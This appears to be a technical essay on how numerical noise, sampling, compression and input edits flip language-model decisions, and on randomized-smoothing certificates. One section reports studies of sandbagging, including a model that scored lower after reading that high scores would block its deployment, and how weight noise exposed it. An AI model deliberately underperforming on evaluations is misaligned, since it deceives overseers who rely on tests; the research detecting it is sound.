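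Because sampling adds a random term to each logit before taking the maximum, a decision's distance from a flip also depends on the random draw. In the procedure that Karvonen and colleagues focus on, the score of token v is

s(v) = z(v) + T · G(v),

where z(v) is its logit, T is the temperature and G(v) is a random number from a Gumbel distribution. This particular distribution makes each token win exactly as often as its softmax probability at temperature T.

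Suppose two tokens have logits of 5.0 and 3.0, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers added to the logits are 0.20 and 2.15. The scores are 5.20 and 5.15, so a perturbation that lowers the margin by 0.06 nats reverses the choice. Under greedy decoding, reversing it would take a shift of more than 2 nats. The random draw can also make a near-tie harder to reverse. With logits of 5.00 and 4.99 and random numbers of 1.5 and 0.1, the first token leads by 1.41 nats.

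If only two tokens compete and both runs use the same random numbers, a small margin shift Δ changes the sampled token with a probability of about

p1 · p2 · |Δ| / T,

where p1 and p2 are the two tokens' probabilities at temperature T. The table applies this to shifts of 0.06 nats that are equally likely to go up or down.

| Margin (nats) | Flip probability, greedy | Flip probability, sampling at T = 1 |
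|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.27% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.015% |

Sampling spreads the flips over many more decisions than greedy decoding does. If margins are evenly distributed, the average flip rate with sampling, at any temperature, is the same as with greedy decoding. So a fixed random seed doesn't make sampled text reproducible if the arithmetic varies.

Without a fixed seed, two runs would differ anyway, so noise matters only through its effect on the probabilities. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this effect in BF16 for four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran each of ten exam questions 50 times in batches with other questions and compared the probabilities up to the first point where any run diverged. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when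 they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, because the same logit shift changes the probabilities much less when one token is nearly certain.

Fu and colleagues conclude that noise can substantially affect sampled text. For a single reply, however, the effect is small compared with that of sampling itself. If a token has a probability of 50%, two independent draws disagree at least half the time. A shift of 0.1 nats raises that probability to 52.5%, which hardly changes how often the draws disagree.

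Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at a temperature of 0.7. They measured the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 under six hardware settings, averaging over 16 runs per problem. The standard deviation across settings was 1.72 points in BF16 and 1.18 in FP32. With 64 runs per problem, BF16 had the smaller deviation, at 0.37 points compared with 0.74 in FP32.

They attribute this variation largely to limited numerical precision. But once two texts diverge, the rest of each text is effectively a new random sample. Independent sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points with 16 runs and up to 1.1 points with 64, so chance could explain the variation. Averaging over many runs reduces it whether it comes from rounding or from sampling.

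### Refusals that change with the batch

Few studies have measured how often internal noise changes a refusal. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), the most direct of them, compared replies to the same prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32, using greedy decoding and FP16 weights. The prompts included harmful requests, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and questions that test for bias. Questions on knowledge and reasoning served as a control.

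In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, automated scoring found changed labels for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the control questions. Kadadekar checked 63 of the changed cases by hand and found that behaviour had really changed in only 17. The others were scoring errors, such as a refusal worded differently. This check lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%, or one prompt in 600, but the new estimate relies on a single reviewer.

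A larger test with 15 models found rates between 0% and 2.39%. The scoring was automated and lacked the same correction, so the true rates are probably lower. Safety labels were no more likely to change than control labels. Across the models, 159 replies changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In a separate test that varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 flips were in the unsafe direction, so the direction seems to depend on the model and setup.

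Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before, to test whether the arithmetic caused the flips. With standard software, 25 texts and 22 labels changed again, but none changed with software that calculates each request the same way at every batch size. The prompts, models and hardware were the same, so this is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused these flips.

Refusals may change less often than texts because they depend mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, such as "I can't" or "Sure". A reply of several hundred tokens contains many near-ties, but most of them come after the model has started to refuse or comply. In Kadadekar's data, models whose texts changed more often with batch size also tended to have more label changes (a correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models).

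There is even less evidence on borderline requests, where refusing and complying are almost equally likely. Larsen measured how consistently Llama 3.1 8B answered each request over 20 replies, at temperatures from 0 to 1. For 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm varied this much. But most of these replies used random sampling, so the result shows which requests are borderline, not how often internal noise flips the model's decision.

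Across all four models, labels varied between random seeds for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Over all 20 replies, 24.9% of requests had at least one label change, but only 11.4% did when partial compliance counted as a refusal. To isolate the effect of internal noise, a researcher could measure the margin between the opening tokens of a refusal and of a compliant reply, then change only the batch size for requests where that margin is small.

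### Weight noise as a test for hidden ability

Large amounts of noise might also reveal a hidden disposition such as sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed that adding noise to the weights could disrupt sandbagging before it destroys the ability itself. As the noise increased, accuracy would then rise before falling.

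They added Gaussian noise to the weights and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, using five random patterns. For each model, they divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. This improvement ratio ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for models instructed to answer wrongly, and from 1.00 to 1.14 for models without that instruction.

The ratio depends heavily on the starting point. A rise from 2% to 10% gives a ratio of 5, while a model that starts at 80% can't exceed 1.25. Taking the best of several hundred tests also raises the ratio by chance, but the models without sandbagging instructions provide a check on this.

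In a more realistic case, Mistral Large was told to do its best but also read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it scored too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 maths problems without noise, while two noisy copies each solved all 30. If each problem had a two-thirds chance of being solved, a perfect score would occur by luck about once in 200,000 attempts. Neither copy mentioned the note in its reasoning. The noise may therefore have worked by making the model ignore the note, which would not necessarily help against sandbagging trained into the weights.

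*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on two models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was too inconsistent to identify sandbagging reliably, and noise also improved some models that were not sandbagging. Training on a single correct example of a task worked better, restoring full performance on that task in both models.

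## What flip experiments can establish about robustness

A researcher who sees few flips under noise may conclude that the model is robust. This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The tested inputs represent the inputs that matter.
2. The noise represents the changes the model will meet in use.
3. A model that is stable under average noise is also stable under the worst perturbation of a similar size.
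4. A stable output is a good output.

### Test sets with large margins

In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that picks one of several named options. They counted how many of the compressed model's decisions differed from the FP32 model's on 1,221 synthetic items similar to Laya's fine-tuning data and 800 questions from public benchmarks.

| | Items like the training data | Public benchmarks |
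|---|---|---|
| Median margin (nats) | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Margins below 1 nat | 4% | 59% |
| Flips in BF16 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Flips with 4-bit weights | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Flips after deleting six layers | 0.9% | 9.1% |

A developer who tested only the familiar items would conclude that BF16 has almost no effect on the model's output and that six of its layers are unnecessary. Laya answers only 37% of the benchmark questions correctly, which makes them an extreme comparison, but they show how strongly a flip rate depends on the margins in the test set.

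Flip rates can vary with the model's confidence even within a single test set. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* also covers Clef, a 27-billion-parameter decision model tested on 31,275 questions. Neither of its two 8-bit versions changed any answers on the 19,233 questions where the original was at least 90% confident. On the other 12,042 questions, one version changed 264 answers (2.2%) and the other changed 520 (4.3%).

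### What zero flips can rule out

If the true flip rate is p and the n decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no flips is

(1 − p)^n.

The chance of seeing no flips in n trials drops to 5% when the true flip rate p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Seeing no flips therefore puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the flip rate, at 95% confidence.

| Independent decisions without a flip | Upper limit on the flip rate | Possible flips per million decisions |
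|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 2,400 | 0.12% | 1,250 |
| 19,233 | 0.016% | 156 |

The limit applies only to the kind of decision in the sample. The limit is 0.016% for Clef's confident questions, but one 8-bit version had a flip rate of 0.84% across all questions, more than 50 times as high.

For zero flips in 2,400 decisions, *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* uses an exact formula and gives a slightly higher limit of 0.15%, because its interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The usual alternative, resampling the data many times, fails here because every resample also has zero flips, so the interval shrinks to zero.

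Tokens from the same text are not independent, since one text may contain many near-ties and another almost none. If each text has m tokens and flips within a text have correlation r, the data are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

independent decisions. Suppose a test covers 100 texts of 300 tokens each and finds no flips. With r = 0, the limit is 0.01%. With r = 0.01, the 30,000 tokens are worth only about 7,500 independent ones, and the limit rises to 0.04%. Data without flips can't reveal r, so a more cautious approach is to count texts. If none of 100 independent texts contains a flip, up to 3% of similar texts could still contain one.

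### Changes that push margins one way

Rounding and compression shift margins up about as often as down, but a change to the input may push many decisions in the same direction. Suppose a model answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions, with margins below 0.2 nats on 100 of its "yes" answers and 100 of its "no" answers. The table shows what happens if every margin shifts by 0.2 nats.

| Direction of the shift | "Yes" to "no" | "No" to "yes" | Total flips |
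|---|---|---|---|
| Random for each question | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Always towards "no" | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always against the current answer | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Random shifts and shifts towards "no" cause the same number of flips, but random shifts leave the total number of "yes" answers unchanged, while shifts towards "no" lower it by 100. An attacker who can choose the direction for each question causes twice as many flips with shifts of the same size.

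Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, measured a shift of this one-sided kind. They asked four models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia in the prompt. They defined the margin as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a negative margin means "no". The margin with the passage, m, was close to a linear function of the margin without it, m0:

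m ≈ a·m0 + b.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark of questions about which objects are in an image, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05 in the equation m = a·m0 + b. The answer changes where m is zero, so the boundary moves from m0 = 0 to m0 = −b/a, or about 1.9 nats.

| Margin without the passage | Predicted margin with it | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | stays "yes" |
| 1 | −0.50 | changes to "no" |
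| −1 | −1.60 | stays "no" |
| −4 | −3.25 | stays "no" |

On this benchmark, 2.3% of the answers changed and the share of "yes" answers fell by 1.8 percentage points. If every answer was "yes" or "no", about nine in ten flips went from "yes" to "no". On another benchmark, MME, 42.0% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers changed and the share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 points when the prompt introduced the passage as a caption that might relate to the image.

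The linear relation is only approximate. On the GQA benchmark, the line fitted to LLaVA also predicts a shift towards "no", but the model answered "yes" 2.3 points more often.

### What carries over from internal noise to input changes

The flip condition also applies to input changes, because it only compares the logits before and after. Decisions with small margins should therefore be the most fragile under both internal perturbations and input changes. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested this with 3,360 French questions and six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They removed apostrophes or accents, or added keyboard typos. The more heavily edited version had changes in about 5% to 10% of its words. Accuracy fell by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points. In every model, correct answers were most likely to become wrong in the quarter of questions with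 the smallest original probability margins.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to other settings. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) replaced names in school maths problems or rewrote numbers, for example changing "$5" to "5 dollars". Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters went from a right answer to a wrong one on 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems. These models wrote out solutions, so an early change in a solution's wording could lead to a different method. The figures also leave out changes from wrong to right, so they don't show how far accuracy fell.

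Han and colleagues also compared the predictions that each layer's activations would give for the original and edited problems. In Mistral-7B, the difference was about 1.7 times as large for flipped answers as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. A large difference at the last layer is expected because they had sorted the problems by whether the answer changed. Their measure of how consistently the difference grew predicted flips only weakly, scoring at most 0.679, where guessing would score 0.5.

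Margins under internal noise can help predict which answers an input change is most likely to flip, but not how many it will flip. This is because the change can shift margins by a nat or more, mostly in one direction, and by an amount that depends on the original margin.

### Turning noise into a guarantee

Because a random perturbation usually has to be about √*d* times as long as an aimed one to cause a flip, few flips under random noise don't rule out a short perturbation that flips the output. Randomized smoothing is a method that uses random noise to rule out such perturbations, but for a modified classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible version of its guarantee for Gaussian noise. It works in four steps:

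1. Make many copies of the input x and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of each copy.
2. Run the original classifier, f, on each copy and count the votes for each class.
3. Return the class with the most votes. This procedure is the smoothed classifier, g.
4. Use the votes to calculate a lower bound pA on the probability of the leading class and an upper bound pB on that of any other class.

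The output of g then stays the same for every perturbation shorter than the certified radius,

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof asks how much a perturbation could lower the leading class's share of the votes. Moving the input also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement, for which the share falls to

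Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − L/σ)

after a perturbation of length L. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 could lower the share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. One of length 0.7 could lower it to 45%.

Certifying a large radius takes many runs, even if all the votes agree. For n unanimous votes, Cohen and colleagues use the lower bound pA = α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. The 3/n rule follows from the same formula with α = 0.05. The table uses α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5.

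| Unanimous votes | Lower bound pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.90 |

The noise is much longer than these radii. In an activation vector with 4,096 entries, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 32. A vote that stays the same under random perturbations of that length may therefore guarantee stability only against perturbations shorter than 1 or 2.

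### Why the original model gets no guarantee

The certificate applies to the vote, not to a single run of the original model. Suppose f returns class B within a distance of 1 from x and class A everywhere else. Noise of length 32 almost never lands in that region, so practically every noisy copy votes for A. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A with a large certified radius, while f returns B at x and can switch to A after a perturbation just longer than 1.

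Cohen and colleagues show that a two-class linear classifier f always gives the same answer as g, the majority vote over f's outputs on noisy copies of the input. Neural networks are not linear, so f and g can differ, and a developer who wants the guarantee for g has to use the vote in practice, not only in the test. With 100 runs per image, the paper's prediction procedure declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 runs, this fell to 1%.

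Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct on 67% of images, and was both correct and certified at that radius on 49%. For a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that the original classifier usually has to be trained on noisy data to give useful certificates.

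### Smoothing in language models

According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), certifying one input takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy runs. Certifying each token of a 1,000-token answer separately, at 100,000 runs per token, would take 100 million runs. Most work on text therefore certifies a single label, such as whether a review is positive.

Words can't be changed by a small amount as pixel values can, so the noise usually hides or replaces them. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, masks random words and replaces them with words of similar meaning. The guarantee is simpler when words are only masked. Suppose each copy of a 20-word review shows only two random words. An attacker who changes one word affects only the 10% of copies that show it, so the leading label's share can fall by at most 10 percentage points. If that share was 75%, the label keeps its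 majority. It also keeps its majority if two words are changed, which affects 19.5% of copies, but changing three affects 28.4% and could reverse the vote.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *CertMoE* that standard attacks broke more than 30% of such certificates for mixture-of-experts models on a set of film reviews. They attribute this to routing, since a changed word can send the text through different experts. But a copy that hides the changed word is identical to the corresponding copy of the original review, so the model uses the same experts for both. Routing alone therefore can't break a correctly calculated certificate for the vote. Other possible causes are attacks on a single run of the original model, which the certificate doesn't cover, and approximations in the calculation.

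Their own method first certifies that the experts stay within a larger pool, then certifies the output of a model restricted to that pool. This reduced the share of broken certificates to zero in some tests. However, requiring two certificates is stricter than requiring one, which could reduce failures whatever their cause.

Other methods add noise to internal vectors. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) perturbs the embeddings of the user's text. One version adds equal noise in all directions, one changes only the vector's length, and one adds noise only at right angles to the vector. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires equal noise in all directions, so it doesn't directly cover the last two versions.

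*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies the Gaussian certificate to a latent vector, an internal representation, in vision models, so the certified radius is a distance between latent vectors. If the radius is 0.64 and a small edit to the input moves the vector by 2, the certificate does not cover that edit. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) makes a similar point, that a useful certificate against network attacks has to cover the changes an attacker can actually make.

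An exact certificate for the original model is possible when the decision depends linearly on whatever changes. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use one for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Training makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The smallest change to the reward model's final weights that brings the advantage to zero has length

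|advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the answer's feature vector and h̄ is the average for the group. With an advantage of 0.3 and a distance of 6 between the two vectors, the radius is 0.05. This has the same form as the distance *g* / ‖w1 − w2‖ for a token decision. It needs no noise or vote, but it covers only changes to the final weights.

### Stable errors

A model that gives every input the same answer never flips. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that always gives the same class a probability of 75%. With two classes and σ = 0.5, randomized smoothing would certify a radius of 0.34 around every input, although the classifier is useless. They also point out that an attacked input can have its own certificate, which may guarantee that small changes won't restore the correct answer.

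A flip can also be an improvement. One 4-bit version of Clef changed 1,000 of the 31,275 answers. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* reports that 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another. Because the number of correct answers fell by only six, a company that compares overall accuracy would find the two versions almost equal, even though users would now get wrong answers to 436 questions that were previously answered correctly.

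Wrong answers also tend to be less stable. Khan and Tiwari found that, averaged over several kinds of compression, 1.73% of Laya's correct answers flipped, compared with 11.46% of its wrong ones. A flip under mild noise can therefore be a useful warning that an answer is doubtful, though a wrong answer given with high confidence would pass this check.

Probabilities can also change a lot while decisions stay the same. Deleting Laya's top seven layers changed only 1.0% of its decisions on the synthetic items but lowered its average confidence from 92% to 35%. A system that sends answers below 80% confidence to a human reviewer would then send most of its answers for review, even though nearly all of them were unchanged.

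### Effects above the noise floor

A real effect can be smaller than the noise floor, which is the difference between two runs of the same model. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured the noise floor by starting the serving program vLLM twice with identical settings and comparing 2,400 decisions.

| Model and format | Flips between two identical servers | Flips compared with BF16 in vLLM |
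|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash, FP8 | 5 | 51 |
| Clef-flash, NVFP4 | 20 | 139 |
| Clef, FP8 | 0 | 39 |
| Clef, NVFP4 | 22 | 136 |

For Clef-flash in FP8, the excess over the floor is 46 flips, or 1.92 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.33 to 2.50. This shows that compression changes more decisions than a restart does, but it isn't an estimate of how many flips compression causes. The two effects don't simply add up, because a restart can push a near-tie over the boundary or reverse a flip that compression caused.

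Three NVFP4 servers running Clef differed from one another on up to 22 decisions, but flipped 137, 139 and 137 decisions compared with the original model. If compression and restart noise shift the margins independently and the shifts are roughly Gaussian, their squared sizes add. Compression alone would then cause about √(137² − 22²), or 135, of the 137 flips. Restart noise would add only about two, which matches the small differences between the three totals.

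One repeat may badly underestimate the floor. Two of these three servers differed in only four decisions, but each differed from the third in 22. The floor also depends on the setup. Khan and Tiwari found no flips in 2,294 decisions when they reran Laya in FP32 with different batch sizes, but all the runs used the same GPU and software.

### What a sound report states

A flip rate is much easier to interpret if the report gives the following details. The examples describe an invented experiment.

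| Detail | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude and unit | 2% of the activation's length | "2% noise" could also mean 2% of each weight |
| Direction | random, equal in all directions | an aimed perturbation of the same length can shift the margin far more |
| Layer | residual stream after layer 12 | later layers can enlarge or shrink the change |
| Margin distribution | 1% of margins below 0.1 nats, average shift 0.08 nats | a confident test set has few decisions that can flip |
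| Reference run | FP32, same fixed text and batch size | a different reference adds flips of its own |
| Noise floor | at most 3 flips between unperturbed runs | some flips may have nothing to do with the perturbation |

Suppose this experiment found 85 flips in 20,000 decisions. A reader can check that number against the margins and shifts. The density of margins near zero is 0.1 per nat, so the expected flip rate is 0.1 × 0.08 / 2, or 0.4%, which is 80 flips. If every shift went against the current answer, the expected number would double to 160. A result of 300 would therefore need another explanation, such as third-ranked tokens often becoming the top choice or the two runs no longer processing the same text.
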